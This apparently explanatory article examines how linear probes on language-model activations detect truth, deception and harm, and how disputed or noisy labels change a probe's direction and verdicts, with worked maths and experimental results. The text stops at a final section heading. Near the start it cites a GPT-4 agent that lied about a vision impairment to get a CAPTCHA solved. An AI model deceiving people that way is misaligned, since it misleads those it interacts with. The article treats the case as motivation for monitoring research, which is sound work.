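# How disputed labels change what honesty and harmfulness probes measure

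## What a probe is and where its labels come from

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and predicts a property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true, a reply is deceptive, or a request is harmful. Researchers train probes on examples that have already been labeled, either by people or by a rule. Competent people disagree about what counts as deceptive or harmful, so they may label the same example differently.

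Developers want probes mainly because they are cheap. Checking every conversation with a second language model can double the cost of serving it, whereas a probe reuses numbers that the monitored model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind now runs such probes on public versions of Gemini. Another reason to use probes for honesty is that a model's own statements may be unreliable. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment, after writing in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot. Marks and Tegmark wanted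 a way to determine from a model's internal activity whether it takes a statement to be true.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model then runs these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's output. These new vectors are the model's activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) focuses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 320 vectors. Researchers usually pick one layer and take either the vector at the last token, which can contain information from the whole text, or the average of the vectors at many tokens.

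To fit a probe they need a contrastive dataset, meaning examples in two classes, such as true and false statements. They run every example through the model, save the activations and attach the labels. A linear probe then reduces to one direction in the space of activations. The simplest way to find it is to average the activations of each class and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of the positive class (say, true statements), μ⁻ is the mean activation of the negative class, and θ is the direction. This is a difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe. To score a new example, the probe multiplies each number in its activation by the matching number in θ and adds the products.

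Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two true statements are at (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two false ones are at (1, 2) and (1, 0). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 1), so the direction, which is the difference between them, is (2, 1). A new statement at (2, 2) scores 2×2 + 1×2 = 6. The true mean scores 8 and the false mean scores 3, so with a threshold halfway between them, at 5.5, the probe classifies the new statement as true.

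Logistic regression, the other common method, also produces a direction and scores examples in the same way. It finds the direction by converting each score into a probability of the positive label and adjusting the weights to minimise the total error over the training examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that difference of means depends only on the centres of the two classes, while logistic regression optimises the classification across all training examples.

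Logistic regression and difference of means can therefore find different directions from the same labels. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel interference from the unrelated feature, which helps it classify the examples but moves the direction away from the one the model uses for truth. Marks and Tegmark fitted directions with both methods on statements about cities, then added each direction to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B while the model classified false statements about Spanish words as true or false. The difference-of-means direction moved the model 77% of the way towards its usual answer for true statements, and the logistic regression direction moved it 13% of the way. Yet the two kinds of probe classified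 the Spanish statements with very similar accuracy.

### Measuring a probe with AUROC

Most papers grade probes by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Take four replies. Two carry the label "deceptive" and score 0.9 and 0.4; two carry the label "honest" and score 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a deceptive reply with an honest one:

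| Deceptive reply | Honest reply | Ranked correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | yes |

The probe ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. If a second rater labels the 0.6 reply deceptive and the 0.4 reply honest, the AUROC rises to 1, although the probe and its scores are unchanged.

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. Poulis and colleagues found that in early layers, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC close to 0 on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

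AUROC also doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. Subtracting 0.5 from all four scores above would leave AUROC at 0.75, but a monitor that flags every reply scoring over 0.5 would go from flagging two replies to flagging none.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe with 4,096 numbers to work with could find a direction for any labels at all. The paper replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four types of probe on true and false statements about animals. On held-out statements, the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, while all four types reached 1.0 with the model's real weights. The probes therefore detect something the model acquired in training, but this test can't show whether that is truth or only a feature that tracks the labels in one dataset.

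### Four sources of labels

Some labels come from a reference list. "The city of Paris is in France" is labelled "true" because the list places Paris in France. Marks and Tegmark built their statements about cities from Geonames, a public database of places. They kept cities of more than 500,000 people in widely recognised countries and wrote one true and one false statement for each. They chose to restrict truth to the factual correctness of a declarative sentence, which leaves out insincere opinions ("I like that plan") and false answers that a user has asked for. They acknowledge that their data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", because they chose uncontroversial statements. Yet one of their sample statements, labelled true, places Sevastopol in Ukraine. Most governments would agree, but Russia has held the city since 2014 and claims it as its own.

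A probe's labels can come from an instruction to the model. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, present 306 true facts to the model twice each, following a design from the research organisation Apollo Research. The opening instruction describes the assistant as honest in one version and deceptive in the other. A user then asks for a fact, and the researchers cut the last five words of the assistant's reply, leaving, for example, "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe receives only the activations over that fragment, which is identical in both versions. The two prompts form an instruction pair. The label records which instruction the model was given, regardless of whether it would have gone on to lie. This labelling assumes that a model told to deceive is already in a deceptive state while it recites the first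 half of a true sentence.

Some labels come from the votes of human raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. A large, demographically varied pool of raters then judged the chatbot's last reply, answering "No", "Yes" or "Unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches. A "Yes" to any question counts as a reason to call the conversation unsafe, so promoting a brand falls under the same heading as facilitating immediate injury. The final label therefore reflects the judgments of the questionnaire's writers, the raters and whoever combines the votes. In one conversation, the chatbot gave what could pass for medical advice, suggesting tea for a cough. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*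 (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that the majority label for it was "unsafe" among college-educated raters and "safe" among raters with a high-school education or less.

A probe's labels can come from another model's ratings. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate messages from 1 to 10 for how much was at stake. An angry message about negligence endangering everyone on a construction site counts as high-stakes, while an exasperated one about a long debate over where to have dinner counts as low-stakes. The researchers labelled scores of 1 to 3 "low-stakes" and 8 to 10 "high-stakes", and discarded everything from 4 to 7. Their prompt didn't define "high-stakes" and told GPT-4o to use its prior knowledge, so the labels depend on how GPT-4o understands the term. The researchers acknowledge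 that their probes may simply replicate that understanding. To support the labels, they report that when they labelled samples by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o somewhat more often than with one another. But the samples came from datasets that already excluded the middle scores, so the comparison mostly covers easy cases.

A written policy reduces the judge's discretion. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a harm probe (a small recurrent network, not a linear probe) entirely on labels from a language-model judge. The judge works through a fixed set of questions drawn from a cyber policy, and can follow both branches when it is uncertain. A passage gets a label only if every branch it could reach ends in the same final answer.

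This kind of filtering is common across the four sources. Marks and Tegmark also used a set of general claims that people had labelled, and kept only those on which no labeller disagreed. This is reasonable because fitting a probe requires clear examples. However, disputed items, which competent raters would label differently or whose labels depend on which reasonable definition is used, tend to drop out of the test data as well as the training data. A high AUROC on the remaining items does not show how the probe treats the disputed ones.

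### Why labels disagree

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons why raters give the same item different labels, and find examples of each in DICES.

Some disagreement is careless or mistaken labelling. DICES raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had answered safely. These raters may have had no quarrel with anyone about what is safe. They were answering a different question. (Oesterling and colleagues worked with all 123 raters, including 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had set aside for poor-quality work, so mistakes of this type may be over-represented.)

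Other cases come from ambiguous instructions. When a user said something objectionable and the chatbot changed the subject, experts labelled the reply safe, but some raters labelled it unsafe because they thought letting the remark pass amounted to accepting it. The policy did not specify whether deflection was enough, so both readings fit its wording.

Raters also disagree because their values differ. In one conversation, the user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responds warmly about the wonders of nature before asking whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while raters from Generation X and older were more likely to accept it. Retraining the raters would not remove this disagreement, because it is about how firmly a chatbot should correct people.

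Mistakes call for quality control, ambiguity calls for a clearer policy, and differences of value call for a deliberate decision about whose view should count. Taking the majority label treats all three the same way, so it discards a minority's considered judgment as if it were a slip. Ambiguity and differences of value are also hard to separate in practice, as Oesterling and colleagues admit, because whoever clarifies a vague rule usually has to choose a side. The distinction between mistakes and differences of value matters for a probe because a mistaken label has a better label that should replace it, while a difference of value may leave two defensible probes.

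### Three things a change of labels can alter

Changing the labels can make them easier or harder for a probe to predict, as measured by AUROC or accuracy on held-out examples. It can also change the probe's direction, which researchers measure by the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if perpendicular, −1 if opposite). Finally, it can change how the probe classifies particular items. Evidence about one of these effects is weak evidence about the others.

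Probes with very different directions can perform about equally well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models handle conflicting instructions, fitted difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions to the same labels. Their average absolute cosine was 0.069, or about 86 degrees apart, yet each method separated the two classes cleanly at the layer chosen for it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar result when the labels stay the same and the model changes. Further training rotated the direction for harmful requests by up to 35 degrees, but a probe fitted on the original model ranked requests about as well on the further-trained models. A rotated direction alone therefore does not show that a probe has begun to detect something else.

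A probe that ranks prompts well can still give unstable verdicts. The same study of rotation found that a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a probe's score, which applies to a single prompt, from its accuracy, which applies to a whole dataset. When disputed items are rare, changes in the probe's verdicts on them may barely affect its accuracy. If 20 of 1,000 test examples are disputed, reversing the verdict on all 20 would change accuracy by at most two percentage points.

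## Theory: when changed labels turn a probe's direction

Whether new labels turn a probe's direction depends on which labels change and how many. Random labelling mistakes among harmful and harmless examples shorten the difference between the two class means without turning it. Disagreement over how to label one recognisable kind of example can turn it, and two probes that classify every clear case the same way may then classify that kind differently. Both results follow from the formula for the difference-of-means probe, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

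### Random errors shorten the direction

Suppose a rater sorts prompts into harmful and harmless and makes some careless mistakes. Let a be the fraction of the prompts labelled harmful that are really harmless, and b the fraction of those labelled harmless that are really harmful. Assume that the mistakes are unrelated to the activations within each true class. The mislabelled harmless prompts then look, on average, like harmless prompts in general, and the same goes for the harmful ones. In expectation, the mean of each labelled class is a mixture of the two true means:

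labelled harmful: (1 − a)μ⁺ + aμ⁻

labelled harmless: bμ⁺ + (1 − b)μ⁻

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives the direction the probe should be expected to find:

(1 − a − b)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

This is the true difference multiplied by a number. If a and b are both 0.2, the difference shrinks to 60% of its length but keeps its direction. If they add up to 1, the two labelled classes contain the same mix of examples and the difference is zero. If they add up to more than 1, the direction reverses. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes contaminated classes with the same pair of mixtures, and rules out the reversal by assuming the two fractions add up to less than 1.

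The fractions a and b differ from the rater's error rate, and the difference is large when one class is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and a rater mislabels 10% of each class. The rater labels 180 prompts harmful, but 90 of them are harmless, so a is 0.5. Of the 820 prompts labelled harmless, only 10 are harmful, so b is about 0.01. A 10% error rate therefore shortens the direction by about half. The probe's ranking of examples, and so its AUROC, doesn't depend on the length of θ, but a threshold set midway between the labelled means moves to about a quarter of the way from the true harmless mean to the true harmful one. The probe then flags more harmless prompts than it should.

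Logistic regression has no such guarantee. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that when every label has the same chance ρ of being flipped, a classifier built from class centroids changes only by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. By contrast, they cite Long and Servedio's proof that random flips can reduce logistic regression and similar methods to guessing. When Van Rooyen and colleagues demonstrated this with 40% of the training labels flipped, a support vector machine misclassified 42% of test examples on average, while the centroid classifier misclassified none. The example is contrived and works only if the classifier has no intercept. They also show that a strong enough penalty on large weights brings logistic regression's direction close to the centroid one. Still, in a relabelling experiment, a lightly regularised logistic regression probe may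 change direction when a difference-of-means probe would not.

Random errors also make the difference-of-means direction less accurate, because they shrink the signal while leaving the sampling noise roughly the same. Suppose the noise in an estimated direction is half as long as the true difference and at right angles to it. The estimate is then about 27 degrees off. With a and b both at 0.2, the signal falls to 0.6 of its length and the estimate is about 40 degrees off. This error has no preferred direction, and more data removes it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of directions like these falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of randomly drawn comparison examples, and confirm it on images, tables and text. If both classes grow together, making up for the factor of 0.6 takes about 2.8 times as many examples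 (1/0.6²).

Experiments on language models fit the derivation. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) studied steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They computed each vector as a difference of means over 800 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair showed a behaviour such as power-seeking and the other did not. When they swapped the two answers in some of the pairs, the vector became much shorter but its cosine with the original barely changed. Steering became noticeably less effective once they had swapped more than 20% of the pairs. They observe that adjusting the vector's length would undo almost all of this loss.

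### Disagreement about one kind of item turns it

The derivation assumed that mislabelled prompts are typical of their class, but disputed items usually aren't. For instance, the DICES replies that deflected an offensive remark probably share features that show up in the activations. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives the general formulas for a flip rate that varies from item to item. Such a rate changes the weight of different items within a labelled class, so the class mean moves away from the items that raters have moved out of the class and towards those they have moved into it.

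With a single kind of disputed item the result is simple. Let h be the mean of the clearly harmful items, s the mean of the clearly harmless ones, and m the mean of the disputed ones. Group A calls the disputed items harmful, and they make up a fraction p of its harmful class. Group B calls them harmless, and they make up a fraction q of its harmless class. The two directions are

θ_A = (h − s) + p(m − h)

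θ_B = (h − s) − q(m − s)

The clear items set the starting direction for both probes. Group A's labels turn it towards the disputed items, and group B's labels turn it away.

Suppose a dataset has 60 clearly harmful items with mean (4, 0), 60 clearly harmless items with mean (0, 0) and 40 disputed items with mean (2, 3). The first coordinate tracks what everyone means by harm, and the second tracks some feature of the disputed items, such as a medical subject. The probe's direction is the harmful mean minus the harmless mean. Group A labels the disputed items harmful, so its harmful mean is (3.2, 1.2), its harmless mean is (0, 0) and its direction is (3.2, 1.2). Group B labels them harmless, so its harmful mean is (4, 0), its harmless mean is (0.8, 1.2) and its direction is (3.2, −1.2). The cosine between the two directions is 0.75, an angle of about 41 degrees.

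Both probes give the clearly harmful mean a score of 12.8 and the clearly harmless mean a score of 0. The disputed mean scores 10.0 with A's probe, well above that probe's midpoint threshold of 5.84, and 2.8 with B's probe, well below its threshold of 6.96. The two probes would look equally good on a test set made only of clear items near the harmful and harmless means.

Adding the disputed items to the test set may not reveal the difference if the researchers report only AUROC. If every item sat exactly at the mean for its kind, both probes would score the disputed items below all the harmful items and above all the harmless ones, so both would have an AUROC of 1 against either A's or B's labels. Accuracy would reveal the difference, because A's probe would get all 40 disputed items wrong by B's labels and score 75%. Real items are more spread out, which would lower these figures, but the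 example shows why a comparison of two label sources needs the probes' verdicts on the disputed items.

The angle is not a reliable guide to how much the verdicts differ, either. With 10 disputed items instead of 40, the directions are only 13 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.97), and the probes still put the disputed mean on opposite sides of their thresholds. If the 40 disputed items had a mean of (2, 0), so that they differed from the clear items only in being halfway to harmful, both groups would get the same direction, (3.2, 0). The disputed mean would score 6.4 with both probes, but A's threshold would be 5.12 and B's 7.68, so the verdicts would still be opposite. A disagreement about where the cutoff for harmful lies moves the threshold, but the direction turns only if the disputed items differ from the clear ones in some other respect.

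Anderson and colleagues turned the vector by replacing some of the pairs for one behaviour with pairs for another. These replacements shifted the cosine systematically, unlike swapped answers, and the vector moved towards the second behaviour. This matches the theory less closely because they used new examples instead of relabelling existing ones. They also found that steering was mostly robust until 10–20% of the data had changed, but that result is an average and may hide different answers on the items that moved the direction.

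### Majority labels, vote shares and dropped items

Researchers with votes from both groups must decide what to do with the 40 disputed items. Suppose 60% of the raters belong to group A, every rater judges every item, and everyone votes with their group.

| Treatment of the disputed items | Direction | Score of disputed mean | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's labels | (3.2, 1.2) | 10.0 | 5.84 | harmful |
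| Group B's labels | (3.2, −1.2) | 2.8 | 6.96 | harmless |
| Majority label | (3.2, 1.2) | 10.0 | 5.84 | harmful |
| Vote shares as labels | (3.01, 0.23) | 6.7 | 5.96 | harmful, narrowly |
| Dropped | (4, 0) | 8 | 8 | on the threshold |

Majority labels reproduce A's probe exactly, so the 40% of raters who disagree have no effect on it. If A's share of the raters fell from 51% to 49%, the probe's direction would jump by 41 degrees. The makeup of the rater pool matters most when opinion is nearly even. Having few raters per item happens to make the change more gradual. With three raters drawn at random from the 60:40 pool, about 65% of the disputed items would get a "harmful" majority and the rest a "harmless" one, and the direction would be close to the one from vote shares.

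To use vote shares as labels, the researchers count each disputed item as 0.6 of a harmful example and 0.4 of a harmless one when they compute the means. The direction then lies between A's and B's and moves smoothly as the shares change. The disputed mean scores slightly above the threshold, which fairly reflects a 60:40 split. With an even split, it would be exactly at the threshold. Readers still can't tell from the score whether an item divides raters or everybody considers it mildly harmful.

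If the disputed items are dropped, the clear items alone determine the probe's direction, which gives the second number no weight. The disputed mean falls on the threshold only because this example puts it halfway between the clear means. If it were at (3, 3), the probe would score it 12 and classify it as harmful, even though no rater's judgment of such items was used in training. A's and B's labels are also aliased, meaning that they agree on every remaining training example, so training can't distinguish between them.

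More data does not stabilize a probe's classification of items this close to the threshold. Wenkmann and Garreau studied a score that counts how many examples of a class a concept direction pushes towards that class, regardless of the size of the push. As they added data, the variance of the direction kept falling, but the variance of the score often levelled off. They attribute this largely to borderline examples for which the push keeps changing sign. Disputed items near a probe's threshold would behave the same way.

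An automatic outlier filter does not avoid the choice between A and B. Anderson and colleagues tried an estimator that gives less weight to points far from the centre of the data. It repaired most of the damage from swapped answers. But when they mixed in pairs for a related behaviour, it sometimes treated the original examples as outliers and moved the vector further towards the related behaviour. Such a filter responds to where the points lie, which is not evidence of which raters are right. Fitting a separate model to each group's labels preserves both verdicts, but someone must then decide which to act on.

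### Telling a real turn from sampling noise

Two directions estimated from real data will almost never have a cosine of 1, even if both sets of labels express the same standard. An observed cosine of 0.75 could therefore mean a 41-degree turn or no turn at all. To account for this, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) splits the patients in its training data into two halves, estimates each direction once from each half, and takes the cosine between the two estimates. It then compares the cosine between two different directions with these split-half cosines instead of with 1.

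This self-agreement is called split-half agreement, and researchers usually average it over many random splits. Each half has only half the data, so the average, r, understates how well two full-sized samples would agree. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, corrects for that:

g(r) = 2r / (1 + r)

If two directions are really the same and their errors are independent, the expected cosine between them is roughly the square root of g(r_A) × g(r_B). Suppose both groups' directions have a split-half agreement of 0.6. Then g is 0.75 for each, and noise alone would produce a cosine of about 0.75 between the groups. If both have an agreement of 0.95, g is 0.97 for each, and a cosine of 0.75 would be strong evidence that the direction turned.

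Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured split-half agreement for sentiment, a simpler property than honesty or harm. They collected 100 pairs of messages for English, Hausa and Yoruba, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair and four pairs on each of 25 topics. They used 10 topics to choose a layer in each of four language models and the other 15 to measure agreement. They randomly split those 15 into groups of seven and eight 100 times, each time computing a difference-of-means direction from each group. They kept all four pairs on a topic in the same group so that shared subject matter could not inflate the agreement.

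At the final token, agreement ranged across the four models from 0.74 to 0.87 for English, from 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and from 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. That order held in all 77 complete comparisons with the topics divided in other ways. The reason is unclear from this study. The languages differ in how finely the models split their words and in how much of each was in the training data. Different native authors also wrote on different topics, so some of the disagreement between halves may come from differences between writers.

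Said and colleagues also compared directions from natively written text with directions from translations, and their results show that a raw cosine can be misleading. For Hausa in one of the Gemma 4 models, the cosine between native text and human translation was 0.43, against an expected 0.74 if the two directions were the same. The 95% interval for the shortfall ran from −0.18 to 0.79, so noise could account for it. For machine translation, the cosine was higher, at 0.58 against an expected 0.82, but the evidence of a real difference was stronger because the interval for the shortfall, 0.04 to 0.45, excluded zero.

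The formula assumes independent errors, which fails when two groups label the same items. In the translation study, text translated into English and back agreed with its source better than the formula predicted in all fifteen comparisons, because it was derived from that source. Groups that rate identical items likewise share most of their sampling noise, so their directions should also agree better than predicted. A cosine that matches the prediction could therefore hide a real turn. A more suitable control is to relabel, at random, as many items as the groups disagree on. In the worked example, moving 40 randomly chosen items from A's harmful class to its harmless class gives an expected direction of 0.6 × (3.2, 1.2), which is shorter than A's direction but points the same way. B's actual labels move the same number of items and give a direction whose cosine with A's is 0.75.

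The amount of data needed for a stable direction varies between datasets. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed difference-of-means vectors in Llama-2-7B-chat for 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's personality and potentially dangerous behaviour. Vectors from repeated draws of 5 to 30 training samples varied so much that the noise hid any differences between ways of writing the prompt, but with 200 to 500 samples the vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99.

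*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's longer treatment of the same datasets, covers the middle of that range. Braun compared vectors from 15 to 150 pairs with a reference vector from 500 pairs, drawing 25 random subsets of each size. For most datasets, the cosine with the reference passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures overstate how stable the smaller samples are, because every subset came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. If the errors are independent across pairs, a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to only about 0.86 between two separate sets of 150. In a relabelling experiment of that size, sampling alone should produce at least that much apparent movement.

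Braun and colleagues also found large turns that neither noise nor changed labels can explain. They wrote the training prompts in seven formats, which differed in whether the prompt included the chosen answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or five worked examples. Vectors from the same 250 samples in different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet no format produced vectors that steered the model clearly better than the others. Anyone comparing two label sources therefore has to keep the format fixed, or the format may account for the whole angle between the two directions.

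### Why an accurate probe can have an unrepeatable direction

A probe classifies well if its direction contains enough of the true difference. The rest of the direction can change from sample to sample without reducing accuracy much, because in thousands of dimensions most of that noise is at right angles to the true difference.

A probe can classify most examples correctly even when training it on a different sample would give a very different direction. Suppose each activation has 4,096 numbers, each varying within a class by a standard deviation of 1, and the true class means are 4 apart. With about 170 examples per class, the noise in the estimated direction has a squared length of 48 (2 × 4,096 / 170), compared with 16 for the true difference. The expected cosine between two independent estimates is 16 / (16 + 48) = 0.25, so the directions are about 76 degrees apart. Each has a cosine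 of about 0.5 with the true direction, which reduces the separation between the classes from 4 standard deviations to 2. A threshold midway between them still classifies 84% of new examples correctly, compared with 98% for the true direction. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so these figures are only illustrative.

The problem is worse for probes that fit a boundary to few examples. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains probes with 2,049 parameters on 64 examples, and notes that accuracy may be robust while the direction is noisy. Many different boundaries separate so few points perfectly. The paper resamples its 32 training pairs with replacement 200 times, refits the probe each time, and counts a direction as stable if the refitted directions have an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. This is an easier test than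 split halves, because each resampled set contains on average about 63% of the original pairs.

The sentiment study also found a gap between probe accuracy and split-half agreement. In the smallest Gemma model, Yoruba directions had a split-half agreement of 0.10, with an interval that included zero, while a logistic regression probe at the same layer was 62.5% accurate. For Hausa in the AfroLlama model, agreement was 0.59 and accuracy 87%. Said and colleagues also computed split-half agreement for the weights of logistic regression probes. It was lower than for difference-of-means directions in all 23 cases they could compare, for example 0.52 against 0.86 for English in the smallest Gemma model. They had chosen the layers to suit the difference of means, which may exaggerate the contrast, but an angle between two logistic regression probes still needs its own baseline.

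A direction can have high split-half agreement and still track the wrong thing. When Said and colleagues averaged AfroLlama's activations over all the tokens of the Yoruba messages, the direction at one layer had a split-half agreement of 0.94, but its cosine with a direction that separated long messages from short ones was 0.997.

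## Experiments that relabel the same statements

In the worked example above, switching from one group's labels to the other's for one kind of item turned the probe's direction by 41 degrees but didn't change how it classified clear items. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, ran a related test on real models. They kept the statements, activations and layer fixed, changed which statements counted as true, and retrained the probe. They then counted how many factually true statements the probe stopped classifying as true. The test covered 21 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean.

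The statements that changed labels describe things that don't exist. Some come from published fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is true in a children's cartoon. Others use names that a program generated, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A model has probably seen text about Bikini Bottom in training, but not about Norminsk.

### A third label

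The real statements, and the invented ones whose names imitate real names, come from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, who argue that truth probes need three labels. Let K be what a model learned in training, φ a statement and ¬φ its negation. With two thresholds, ζ and ξ, their definitions are

true: P(φ | K) ≥ ζ

false: P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ

neither: P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ

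A statement is "neither" when the model has too little support for either the statement or its negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad put contested claims in this class, along with vague claims and claims about things missing from the training data. If both thresholds are 0.7, a contested claim could be "neither" because the training text is split, so the claim and its negation each have a probability of 0.5. An invented claim could also be "neither" because there is no relevant text, so the claim and its negation each have a probability of 0.1.

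A two-valued probe puts a single threshold on a single direction, so it has to classify every statement as true or false, including the "neither" statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that a difference-of-means probe gave these statements scores that it treats as confidently true or confidently false, rather than scores near the threshold. Even a score near the threshold would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model is unsure or that the probe can't detect what the model has learned.

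Their alternative is a probe called sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), which fits separate directions for true, false and neither, each against the other two classes. It uses every token, whereas most truth probes use only the last. It first fits a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, to whole statements. It then gives the positive label only to the highest-scoring tokens in the part that makes the statement true or false, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and fits a second support vector machine to individual tokens.

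Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude from 16 models that language models encode a third signal, distinct from true and false. But all the "neither" statements in their datasets are about invented things, so the signal may partly reflect unfamiliar names. The result is weak evidence about how a model represents a claim that is often disputed in its training data.

### Counting fiction as true

Dies and colleagues train sAwMIL to separate "true" from "not true". The table shows four of their statements about cities, with their labels in the baseline and in the condition where fiction counts as true.

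| Statement | Baseline label | Label when fiction counts as true |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Surat is located in India. | true | true |
| The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic. | not true | not true |
| The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean. | not true | true |
| The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates. | not true | not true |

The other conditions work the same way with different groups. Two count invented statements as true, one with names that imitate the spelling of real names and the other with names that imitate the spelling of fictional ones. Another covers only the fictional statements that are true within their story. The last condition is a control that labels random vectors "true". These vectors have the same overall statistics as the model's activations but don't correspond to any statement.

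Dies and colleagues test each retrained probe on real truths that they held out of training. Let B be the set of these that the baseline probe classifies as true, and R the part of B that the retrained probe no longer classifies as true. The retraction rate is

ρ = |R| / |B|

For cities, the baseline probes got 12,391 of 13,125 verdicts on held-out truths right, pooled across all 21 models. Probes retrained with fiction counted as true no longer classified 271 of these as true, a retraction rate of 2.2%. They also gained 296 of the 734 truths that the baseline probes had missed, which Dies and colleagues call expansions, so they recognised slightly more truths overall. The retraction rate leaves out these gains, and neither count covers false statements, so a probe that had become more likely to classify any statement as true would look stable.

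### How many verdicts change

The median retraction rate across models stays below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicine and 0.08 for word definitions. The next table gives rates calculated from the pooled counts, for sAwMIL and for the difference-of-means probe that Dies and colleagues fitted as a check.

| Counted as true | sAwMIL: cities | medicine | words | Difference of means: cities | medicine | words |
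|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 5.7% | 13.3% |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 20.4% |
| All fictional statements | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Fictional, true in the story | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% | 40.0% | 53.5% | 78.9% |

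The sAwMIL rates are low considering how many labels changed. The word dataset has 2,469 true statements and 3,500 statements about invented words that are spelled like real ones. When these count as true, nearly three-fifths of the "true" class is statements like "Dostab is a scencer". The retrained probes still recognised 95% of the real definitions that the baseline probes had.

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar, invented statements generally disturb a model's judgments more than familiar fiction does. For sAwMIL, the pooled counts support this only modestly. Invented statements caused more retractions than fiction in medicine, about the same number for words, and fewer for cities. The city dataset also has 1,752 invented statements, which use made-up names spelled like real ones, but only 700 fictional statements, so the number of changed labels could explain a difference between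 the two conditions.

The random vectors serve as a control. For words, labelling the random vectors as true led to a 4.8% retraction rate, compared with 5.1% to 5.7% for the invented statements. Most of these retractions therefore probably involve statements so close to the boundary that almost any change to the training data would flip them. The meaning of the relabelled statements seems to add less than one percentage point to the retraction rate.

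### Why difference-of-means probes move more

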